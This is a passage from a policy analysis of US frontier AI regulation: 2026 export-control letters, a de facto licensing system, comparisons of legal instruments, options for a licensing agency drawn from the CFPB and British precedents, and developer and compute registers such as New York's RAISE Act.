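Much of the legal argument is about whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling it an export is a considerable stretch. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS has taken a similar view of ordinary cloud software. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that remote access isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Members of Congress had also proposed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests they didn't think it already had that power.

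Commerce's best reply is probably that access might eventually give away some of the technology, because a foreign developer could train its own model on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the US exclude finished programs, even though an engineer can sometimes work backward from one to its source code.

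The letter also went further than the regulation behind it seems to allow. That regulation concerns military intelligence users in particular countries, but Lutnick's requirement applied to every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more favorable to the government, finding the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

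Commerce may also have skipped the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before officials identify an emerging technology for control. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the department had followed it in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Representative Liccardo's office, 2026). Kessler's later testimony explained how BIS usually handles "is informed" letters but didn't settle whether a letter can replace that process.

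No court resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce ended the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An order that ends soon enough can therefore escape court review, which is convenient for the officials who issue it but leaves the next administration unsure whether the power exists.

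Courts did examine another fast action against Anthropic. In February and March 2026, Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing business with it. A judge blocked the Pentagon's measures (Washington Examiner, *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*). The judge called the government's administrative record, the file of evidence that an agency gives a court to justify its decision, "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Officials who act within hours or days have little time to build this record, so they can lose the case later.

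### Voluntary review or licensing in fact

On June 26, the day Commerce partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had planned an open launch, but the government asked it to start with a limited one. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration approved a broad launch twelve days later, on July 8. There is no public sign that a legal order backed the request. But when a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

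The voluntary framework followed in August. A White House official said the 60-day deadline had been met, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and on August 4 the companies at a White House meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the framework. The administration did not publish the text. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that much of the industry didn't know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. The text was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

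Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but leaves out open models. If so, the reviews miss the releases that are hardest to reverse. Export law has a similar gap. According to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo on what the government could do without a new statute, the export rules generally don't apply to software or data that the owner has made public without restrictions. A developer that had already published its weights could argue that the rules don't cover them.

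The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system. It argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but together they let the administration decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* took a similar view soon after the June 12 letter. It cites an Axios report in which an official said the administration had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. If so, the first company known to have refused a voluntary request received a binding order within days.

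The administration describes the reviews as voluntary, and a developer can legally release a model without one. Kessler pointed to the June order as the current framework and said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Trump has since spoken of "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), which notes that the September accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. The administration has kept negotiating with companies instead of writing rules. On December 3, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board committee review by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

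Both descriptions seem partly right. A developer doesn't need permission to release a model, but one that refuses a request now has good reason to expect an export letter. The claim that every frontier release needs approval has less support, because it relies mostly on what happened to two companies in one month, along with ARI's less specific statement that the administration regularly prevents releases.

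Even if this is licensing in practice, it lacks published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal, as the encryption rules of the 1990s did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 27, Anthropic and OpenAI disliked the case-by-case approach and were pushing for a codified process. Anthropic had accepted on the day of the letter that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments if it did so under a transparent statutory process.

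### Two earlier controls that a new administration removed

The Biden administration had also used fast legal instruments for AI, and neither of the two main ones lasted long. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing very capable models. The companies had to describe how they trained and protected these models, who held the weights, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave (red-teaming).

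*Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* traces this duty to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president gather information for national defense. Commerce announced on social media that by January 29, 2024, 91 days after the order, it had begun requiring reports. When the memo appeared, the department had not published a rule or notice specifying what companies had to report.

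Critics said the act was meant to encourage production, not restrict it. According to the memo, this argument is legally dubious, but the use of section 705 was unusual. The 2023 order required reports indefinitely, whereas Commerce had mostly used the section for one-time surveys of defense industries and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994. No court had to decide the matter. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, less than a year after the reports began. The act remained in force, but in 2019 Congress had renewed it only until September 2025.

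The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was even shorter-lived. It controlled exports of model weights and set country-by-country caps on exports of advanced chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, although a regulation should have been harder to remove than an executive order. The new administration said the rule had "stifled American innovation".

The Harvard Law Review essay says BIS rescinded the rule, while Mayer Brown refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. If the rule is only unenforced, a later administration might be able to revive it without writing a new one. The difference hardly mattered to an exporter in 2025, since the government had abandoned the rule within about four months either way.

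The decision left Commerce with fewer options a year later. The rule would have created an export category for model weights, a more conventional basis for controlling a model than the theory in the June 12 letter. But the category might not have been enough, because it covered weights and not access to a model that stays on the developer's servers.

### The five instruments compared

Both of these controls ended because a new president opposed them, not because a court struck them down. A government choosing a legal power therefore has to consider whether it would survive a change of leadership as well as a court challenge.

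| Instrument | Main steps | Time to legal effect | Main weakness in court | How a successor removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order or letter under existing law | An agency finds a power in a statute and notifies the company | Hours in June 2026 | The statute may not cover AI, or the evidence may be thin | Another letter |
| Executive order | The president signs, and agencies carry it out | At once for agencies; at most 91 days before companies had to report under the 2023 order | Any duty on companies needs a statute behind it | Another executive order, as early as the first day |
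| Interim final rule | The agency publishes a binding rule and considers comments afterwards | Before the agency has considered comments | Same as for an ordinary rule, plus the complaint that the agency should have listened first | A new rule, or a decision not to enforce |
| Ordinary rule | Draft, public comments, then a final rule with replies | After all three steps | The rule may go beyond the statute or leave serious comments unanswered | Usually a new rulemaking, though officials can stop enforcing much sooner |
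| Statute | Both chambers pass it, and the president signs or Congress overrides a veto | The date in the law, often long after passage | Constitutional limits, such as free speech | Repeal by Congress, though a hostile agency can enforce it weakly |

Extra staff can only partly speed up an ordinary rule, because companies and the public need time to read the draft and reply. With an interim final rule, the agency collects comments after the rule takes effect. This makes most sense when Congress has already granted the power and the danger can't wait for comments. Neither kind of rule can make up for a missing statute, as the Federal Aviation Administration found when a court struck down its register of hobby drones.

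BIS could have followed its June letter with a more general measure. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials had identified the technical features that worried them, BIS could publish those features under 0Y521, a holding category of the export control list. Developers would then know in advance which models were likely to need a license, and the same test would apply to every developer. This wouldn't settle the dispute about whether access is an export, but it would end the reliance on private letters.

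Existing laws can also support parts of a licensing regime. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* suggests that the president could, in theory, use the Defense Production Act to allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met licensing requirements. This would be a drastic step, since no president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War. The president could take a milder step under the same act by approving voluntary agreements between companies, which would protect them from antitrust suits if they agreed on shared safety standards or a slower pace for large training runs. But the memo broadly concludes that existing powers cannot support a full system of tracking and licensing.

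Only a statute can supply the rest, and it is by far the slowest of the five. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Mondaq (2026) describes as the first comprehensive federal AI framework proposed in Congress. It would require disclosures and outside audits, but not licensing. Over the next six months, Commerce imposed and lifted its controls, the White House finished its framework and six companies signed an accord, while Congress still had no consensus on a bill. Passing a law wouldn't end the wait, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and agencies sometimes miss the deadlines Congress sets.

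### Putting the emergency power in the statute

The statute takes longest, so work on it has to start first, even if officials use faster powers in the meantime. Those powers are probably best used to gather information. If a court later rejects a reporting duty, the damage is smaller than if it rejects a shutdown, and officials can still use what they learned after the duty ends.

Emergencies are harder to handle this way, because a government may need to stop a model within hours. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It suggests that Congress give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosures, court review and possibly a congressional override. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are two attempts to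 create such a power.

The June controls lasted eighteen days, so a right to a court hearing after a month would have been no use to Anthropic or its customers. To help in such a case, the law would have to require officials to give the developer their evidence within a day or two and let a judge hear the case within about a week. The judge would have to see any classified evidence in private. Officials would also have to start assembling their evidence before they sent the order, which would slow them down a little but give them a much better chance of defending the order.

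## Setting up the agency that will issue licenses

A law that requires licenses is of little use until someone can review the applications. The closest US equivalent to an AI licensing agency is a small testing office in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has no power to stop a release or require a developer to hand over a model. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research.

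Congress could enlarge this office, give the work to another department or create a new agency. Its choice will affect how soon reviewers can start work and who can overrule them.

### The bodies that test models now

Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with much more money. The Associated Press reports that its budget is about eight times the US center's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at almost six times, because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million federal loan to the center. Both comparisons imply that the British institute spends roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

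Transformer also reports that the institute has more than three times as many staff as the US center. The institute had over 100 technical staff in 2025, so the US center probably has a few dozen people. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of the most capable models.

The difference in size seems to matter. The safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the US center. Neither body has regulatory powers, so legal authority can't explain the difference in findings. Secrecy might explain part of it, since in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments.

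The center has also struggled to keep a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports that his successor left after three months. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the center's parent body, then became acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked center officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that this could politicize the center's findings, while others think it could bring the center more influence and money. Politicization would be a greater worry at a licensing agency, because being refused a license could hurt a developer far more than a bad test report.

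### New agency, existing department or interim body

A new agency would gather AI experts in one place and build institutional memory, which *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), a memo from the US think tank SCSP, lists as an advantage. It would also have no older mission competing for its attention. But it would start without a payroll, offices or staff with security clearances. It would oversee perhaps five to ten frontier developers, which also employ many of the experts it would need.

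Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a House committee in July that people able to test advanced AI models can easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he wants to recruit them for "tours of duty". These temporary posts would bring in skilled people fairly quickly, but a reviewer who expects to work for a developer in two years has a reason not to annoy it. Barring reviewers from joining a license applicant soon after they leave the agency would reduce that conflict but make hiring harder.

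An existing department could start sooner because it already has lawyers, buildings and a personnel office, but its other work may conflict with licensing. The Commerce Department's main mission is to promote economic growth, and Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving the center to the Energy, War or State departments for this reason. The Energy Department's own history includes a similar conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, and the Energy Department later inherited the promotional side.

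An interim body can start work without a statute. Its staff can write guidelines and practice inspections while the legislature debates, but they can't refuse permission to a company that ignores the guidelines.

These options can be combined. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants Congress to turn the existing center into an independent regulator outside Commerce. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes expanding the center into a larger body but keeping it inside NIST. Both plans keep the existing testers, which seems right because an agency separate from the center would probably spend its first months trying to hire the same people.

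### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's first year

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is a useful example because Congress created it with a deadline and auditors recorded its progress. President Obama signed the law on July 21, 2010. It let the Treasury secretary set the date when most of the bureau's powers would take effect, between six and 18 months later (Congressional Research Service, 2011). Treasury chose July 21, 2011, to give the bureau a year to hire and plan (Federal Register, 2010). On that date, the bureau would take over consumer protection work from seven other agencies.

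Preparations for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) began before the law creating it passed. According to the Federal Reserve and Treasury Offices of Inspector General's *Review of CFPB Implementation Planning Activities* (2011), Treasury commissioned a study of earlier agency start-ups in May 2010, and officials drew up a plan for the bureau in July, the month the bill became law.

**Appointing a head.** The bureau had no director on the date it took over other agencies' work, because Senate Republicans refused to confirm one unless Congress changed the bureau's structure. The Treasury secretary could carry out the inherited work but could not use most of the bureau's new powers, so it couldn't begin supervising payday lenders and many other companies that weren't banks. Obama appointed Richard Cordray during a disputed Senate recess in January 2012, and the bureau began supervising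 these companies within days. The Senate didn't confirm him until July 2013, three years after the law passed. An AI licensing law could avoid this delay by naming an official who can use all of the agency's powers until the Senate confirms a head.

The law gave the bureau a share of the Federal Reserve's earnings, so it didn't depend on Congress's annual spending bills. By June 21, 2011, Treasury had requested more than $135 million for start-up work. The bureau expected to spend about $143 million in fiscal 2011 and $329 million in fiscal 2012.

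**Hiring.** The bureau hired nearly 500 people in its first year, according to CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues report on agency progress*, and planned to have more than 1,200 by the end of 2012. Senior posts took longer to fill. About a month before the transfer date, it had filled four of its six top posts below the director and 19 of the 35 posts at the next level. It set its first pay scale in February 2011, almost seven months after the law, and later refined it to match pay at other financial regulators.

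**Premises and computing.** The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau borrowed much of what it needed from Treasury. According to GAO, Congress's audit office, Treasury provided administrative support throughout the first year. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2011) found that the bureau still relied on Treasury's computer systems in November 2011, four months after other regulators transferred powers to it. An AI agency would find it harder to borrow equipment, because ordinary office networks aren't secure enough to hold model weights. Its staff could test models on the developers' own computers at first, but that would make them depend on the companies they were judging. The Energy Department's national laboratories are probably the best source of temporary help, because they have secure sites and supercomputers.

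By July 1, 2011, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had nearly finished its examination handbook, but it had more work to do on companies outside banking. In many of those markets it could supervise only "larger participants", a term it first had to define in a rule. The rule was due in July 2012, and staff asked for public comments on six possible markets a year earlier (CFPB, 2011). Staff also began testing simpler mortgage forms before the bureau had the power to require them, and received 13,096 comments on the first two designs. An AI agency could likewise circulate draft application forms before its licensing powers begin.

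**Taking over staff and powers.** By June 30, 2011, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had offered transfers to 349 employees of other agencies; 172 had accepted and others had yet to reply. HousingWire's *CFPB prepares bank examination process* reports that the bureau planned to start with more than 100 staff reviewing 111 large institutions. Many of these examiners came from the agencies that previously did this work.

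After a year, the bureau was ready to do work that other agencies had done before it, but its new work took longer. An AI licensing agency would inherit almost no established licensing work. Even if it took every CAISSI employee, it would start with a few dozen people instead of hundreds of experienced examiners. It would also oversee far fewer companies, so it would need fewer reviewers, but writing its rules would take just as long.

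The bureau has since lost some of its independence. Congress had barred the president from removing the director without good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020). In February 2025 an acting director ordered staff to stop nearly all work and declined to request more money from the Federal Reserve. Guaranteed funding protects an agency from Congress's spending decisions, but it does little if the agency's head doesn't want to spend the money. Congress could give an AI agency some protection by requiring it to publish its decisions and letting applicants sue when it misses a deadline.

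### Britain's voluntary embryology licenses

Britain began licensing embryo research and some fertility treatment years before it had a statute. In 1984 a government committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a statutory licensing authority for both. Parliament didn't pass a law until 1990, but in 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. Its members issued guidelines, visited clinics and approved research projects, but a clinic that ignored them broke no law.

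The authority changed its name to the Interim Licensing Authority in 1989. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on November 1, 1990, and made it a crime to create or keep human embryos outside the body without a license. The new Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority took over licensing on August 1, 1991.

The British regulator went from statute to licensing in nine months, faster than the CFPB managed with its new powers. But six years of voluntary inspections had come first, and clinics already knew roughly what inspectors would ask. The whole process took seven years from the Warnock report.

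Researchers also had a strong reason to cooperate. In early 1985 a large majority of MPs voted for a bill to ban embryo research, and it failed only because it ran out of parliamentary time. A voluntary system gave scientists a way to show that a ban was unnecessary. AI developers may have a similar reason to cooperate while Congress considers stricter laws. But they face much greater commercial pressure, and a company that waits for voluntary approval can lose customers to one that doesn't.

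### The agencies proposed for AI

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a plan for licensing frontier models before release. The text, which the policy archive AGORA has reproduced as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), offered four possible hosts:

- a body drawn from several agencies, like the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks
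- the Commerce Department, which contains NIST and the export control bureau
- the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and long experience with classified information
- a new agency, since the risks don't fit neatly within any existing one

That December the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have put the Commerce Department in charge. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department instead in their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The table compares these bills with two proposals from 2026, the Great American AI Act draft and Representative Jayapal's charter framework.

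| Proposal | Host | Money | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | New office in Commerce | $50 million | Could prohibit a release after review |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | New program in Energy | No amount set | Developers outside the program could not release models |
| Great American AI Act draft | Existing center in Commerce | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees | Would license private auditors, not developers |
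| National AI Charter framework | New authority, with Congress deciding on the largest companies | Charter fees | Companies would need a charter, and high-risk systems would need approval |

The 2024 bill dropped the requirement for a license. A developer would test its own model and send the results to officials, who could then review the model within 90 days. The developer could release the model unless officials prohibited it.

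The bill's timetable also looks too short. Commerce would have had 180 days to set up the office. The rules, testing standards and evaluation methods were due within a year of enactment, which left about six months to write them. The bill assigned this work to an under secretary who needed Senate confirmation, and a delay like the CFPB's could have used up the whole year.

The hiring provisions were better because they would have given the office a staff of useful size without the wait for ordinary federal recruitment. Eight named agencies would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more. The office could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay.

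The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would create an interim body with legal powers. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to start a testing program, and developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licenses and a new agency. Officials could therefore learn from real tests before designing a license. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill would also ban releasing models outside the program, but it doesn't delay the ban until the program starts, so developers might have to join a program that didn't yet exist.

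The main advantage of the Great American AI Act draft is its funding. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a tenfold increase in the center's annual appropriation, fees from large developers and auditors, and special pay for technical experts. The commerce secretary would appoint the director without a Senate vote. This would be quicker than the process in the 2024 bill, but the secretary could probably replace the director just as quickly.

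Even if Congress passed the draft, the $100 million a year would not be guaranteed, because an authorization only permits spending and Congress has to provide the money in a separate law. The draft has not become a bill, and a narrower one, H.R. 9363, would authorize only $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, told the July hearing that the center would probably need closer to $100 million. He had already offered and withdrawn an amendment for that amount. FedScoop reports that he thought it was too early to know what the center would need, while Transformer attributes the $20 million figure to a House spending limit.

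Jayapal's framework funds its National AI Charter Authority from charter fees instead of annual appropriations. If ten companies split a $100 million annual budget equally, each would pay $10 million a year, which is small for a company that spends more than $1 billion on research. Congress would still have to provide start-up money, because the authority would need staff before it could issue charters and collect fees. Relying on a few large payers could also make the authority reluctant to revoke a charter. A levy on all developers above a certain size, whether or not they hold a charter, would reduce that problem.

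Broadband Breakfast reports that the authority would also manage federal testing, with advice from a bipartisan council of state attorneys general. Congress would keep the power to charter the largest companies. This would make agency capture less of a concern in those decisions, but each charter would presumably need a majority in both chambers. Lawmakers would find it hard to judge a technical application on its merits, and a company could wait a long time for a vote.

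Of the four proposals, the Great American AI Act draft would probably produce a working office soonest, because the center already has testers and agreements with developers. To become a licensing agency, the center would also need secure computers for testing models and the power to refuse applications. The Department of Energy could provide the computers without housing the agency.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the White House accord

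President Trump created a new federal AI body, the Super Intelligence Force, without waiting for Congress, and announced it on October 4, 2026. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it adopted its charter on October 15, so its report would be due around February 12, 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Kupor could be useful to a future AI agency because his office oversees many of the hiring rules that slow recruitment.

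El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reports that the announcement did not indicate what authority the Force has, and that nothing published by then gave it a role in enforcing the September accord. The Force's leaders have warned companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated", and one of them is building a system for companies to report breaches and jailbreaks. Yet Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the Force's charter proposes studying whether the law should require such reports. For now, any real pressure on a company would have to come from the members' own agencies or other parts of the government, such as Commerce, through its export controls.

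The White House accord also has no statute behind it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which six companies agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to oversee them, an outside auditor and review by the board. Reuters reports that the companies have since agreed to dates for these steps. By December 31, 2026, each company will hire its auditor, form its internal team and announce a process for monitoring whether models access systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum internal standards in place and aims to hold its first board committee review.

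The companies' standards are therefore due about two weeks before the Force's report. Unless officials publish their expectations sooner, each company will decide what to measure before the government says what information it wants.

The British voluntary system was stricter. Its inspectors judged every clinic by the same guidelines and didn't work for the clinics they visited, whereas the AI companies will hire their own auditors. The administration could move closer to the British model by asking all six companies to use common tests and send the audit results to CAISSI. The center's staff would then gain experience reviewing safety evidence, which they could bring to a licensing agency if Congress later created one.

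## Registering developers and tracking computing power before licensing

A new licensing agency needs to know who its applicants will be, and the easiest way to find out is to make developers register. Registration doesn't require technical standards or many expert reviewers, so an agency can start it before its safety tests are ready. The register gives inspectors a list of places to visit and helps the agency estimate how many reviewers to hire.

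A developer who wants to hide won't register, so officials need another source of information to find those who don't. For AI, the best source is probably computing power, because large training runs need thousands of chips that someone has to sell, house and supply with electricity.

### What an AI register would hold

The EU already requires developers to notify it of their largest models, but a register meant to prepare for licensing would also cover the developers themselves and their facilities.

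| Entry | What the developer would report | How officials could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal names, owners, affiliates, research spending | Corporate filings and audited accounts |
| Facilities | Address, operator, number and type of chips | Chip sales records, electricity use, a visit |
| Large training runs | Planned start, chips and total operations, then the actual figures | Site logs, compared with chip numbers, running time and power use |
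| Models | Training compute, completion date, where the weights are, who has access | Tests of the model, interviews with staff |
| Security contacts | People who can respond at any hour | An unannounced call |
| Incidents | What happened, when, and whether it involved internal use | Reports from victims, employees and the public |

Training runs are the most useful entry and the hardest to check. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example of a 10^26 run would draw roughly 40 megawatts, including their servers and cooling. A developer that had declared only 5,000 chips at that site would struggle to explain its power use. But to learn what the chips were doing, inspectors would need the site's logs, which a dishonest developer could alter.

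The agency doesn't need all six entries at once. It could start with company names and contacts, then add training runs once it had staff who could interpret the figures.

### The register of dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, whose "registration" works much like a license, shows how long it can take to get from a list to real checks. Congress passed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act in June 2002, after the anthrax letters of 2001. Earlier rules mainly covered laboratories that shipped or received dangerous pathogens. The new act also covered possession, so the government first had to learn who had them. The Agriculture Department lists a notice on possession dated August 12, two months after the act passed, under the *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, which was part of the larger act.

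| Date | Step | Months after the act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 | The act becomes law | 0 |
| December 2002 | Two departments publish interim rules | 6 |
| February 2003 | The rules take effect | 8 |
| April 2003 | The FBI sets up a unit for security checks | 10 |
| November 2003 | Deadline for checks on existing holders; 3,855 applications pending | 17 |
| June 2004 | 401 applications pending | 24 |
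| March 2005 | The departments publish final rules | 33 |

The rules came fairly quickly because the act called for an interim final rule, as the health department explained in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2002). The health and agriculture departments published separate rules on the same day. Because some pathogens were on both lists, the departments set up a single reporting system so laboratories wouldn't have to file everything twice, according to AVMA's *Regulations amended for select biologic agents* (2003).

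Laboratories that already held these pathogens lawfully could keep working while they applied. According to the Federal Register (2003), the departments phased in some requirements to avoid disrupting or ending research projects. The institutions and the individuals who needed access had until November 12, 2003, to pass an FBI security check.

The FBI's director didn't assign the checks to a division until March 25, 2003, more than six weeks after the health department's rule took effect, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The new unit opened in April and had about seven months to check thousands of people. In November it still had 3,855 pending applications, 628 of which had waited more than 45 days.

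Shortly before the November 12 deadline, the program's acting director said officials hadn't decided what to do about researchers whose paperwork was complete but whose checks were late, according to The Scientist's *US amends select agent regs*. On November 3, the departments amended their rules to allow provisional certificates and provisional access. To qualify, applicants had to get all the required information to the government by the deadline, according to *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002*, from the Agriculture Department's inspection service (APHIS). Laboratories that had held pathogens since February faced different conditions from newcomers.

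The provisional certificates prevented a shutdown, but they let some people keep handling dangerous pathogens before anyone had finished vetting them. By June 2004 the FBI had cut the pending applications by about 90% and cleared the backlog. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General blamed the backlog on processing problems, which suggests that the FBI could have avoided much of it by setting up and testing the unit before the rules took effect.

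An AI agency might face a similar problem if it required background checks for everyone with access to a frontier model's weights. The agency could have its register ready and still wait for another part of the government to do the vetting. Congress could reduce the risk of delay by naming the vetting body in the statute and funding it from the day the law passes.

### The drone register and Taylor v. Huerta

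The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) built its drone register much faster. On October 19, 2015, the transportation secretary announced that owners of small drones would have to register, and he appointed a task force to work out the details. The task force reported in about a month. The FAA published an interim final rule on December 16, and the registration website opened on December 21, nine weeks after the announcement.

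The FAA wanted registration in place before Christmas, when it expected people to receive hundreds of thousands of new drones. An owner gave a name, address and email, paid $5, and received one number to put on every drone they flew for fun. The rule covered drones weighing from about half a pound to 55 pounds. Nearly 300,000 owners registered in the first 30 days.

The FAA registered drones quickly and with public cooperation, but its legal power to do so was doubtful. In 2012 Congress had barred the agency from making any new rule about model aircraft, a category that included drones flown as a hobby. John Taylor, a hobbyist, challenged the register in court. The FAA argued that an old statute already required all aircraft to be registered and that it was only starting to enforce that requirement against hobbyists. On May 19, 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, the federal appeals court in Washington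 unanimously rejected that argument and struck down the rule for hobby drones, but left it in force for commercial ones.

The FAA offered hobbyists refunds and let them ask for their records to be deleted. Congress restored the register in a defense spending law that President Trump signed on December 12, 2017, almost seven months after the ruling.

An AI register could probably go online just as fast, since it would list perhaps ten companies instead of hundreds of thousands of people. Getting a statute that clearly covers it would be harder. If a court struck down a register with a weak legal basis, it could order the agency to delete the records, and companies that had cooperated might be less willing to do so again.

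The drone register also shows that a list can reveal little about people who ignore it. The FAA had no complete record of drone buyers to check the register against. AI regulators are better placed to find those who don't register, because large developers are few and conspicuous.

### New York's register of AI developers

Under a New York statute, large developers must register with the state by January 1, 2027, through an online portal that opened on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). An earlier Infobae report, *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), described registration as mandatory in November, but registration only opened that month.

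The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) runs the register. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. According to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, the governor announced DIGIT's first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, in September. Other department staff had already been working on the law, so the portal could open about seven weeks later. The legislation took longer. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the RAISE Act passed in June 2025, the governor signed it in December, and a final, amended version followed in March 2026.

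A company must register if it has trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, and develops, deploys or operates such a model in New York. Companies with headquarters elsewhere aren't exempt, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* points out. Smaller frontier developers don't have to register, but they must publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

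*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, requires a developer to file a short statement giving its names, its main address and any New York offices, and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. Developers renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes or they transfer ownership of a model. They also share the cost of running the program.

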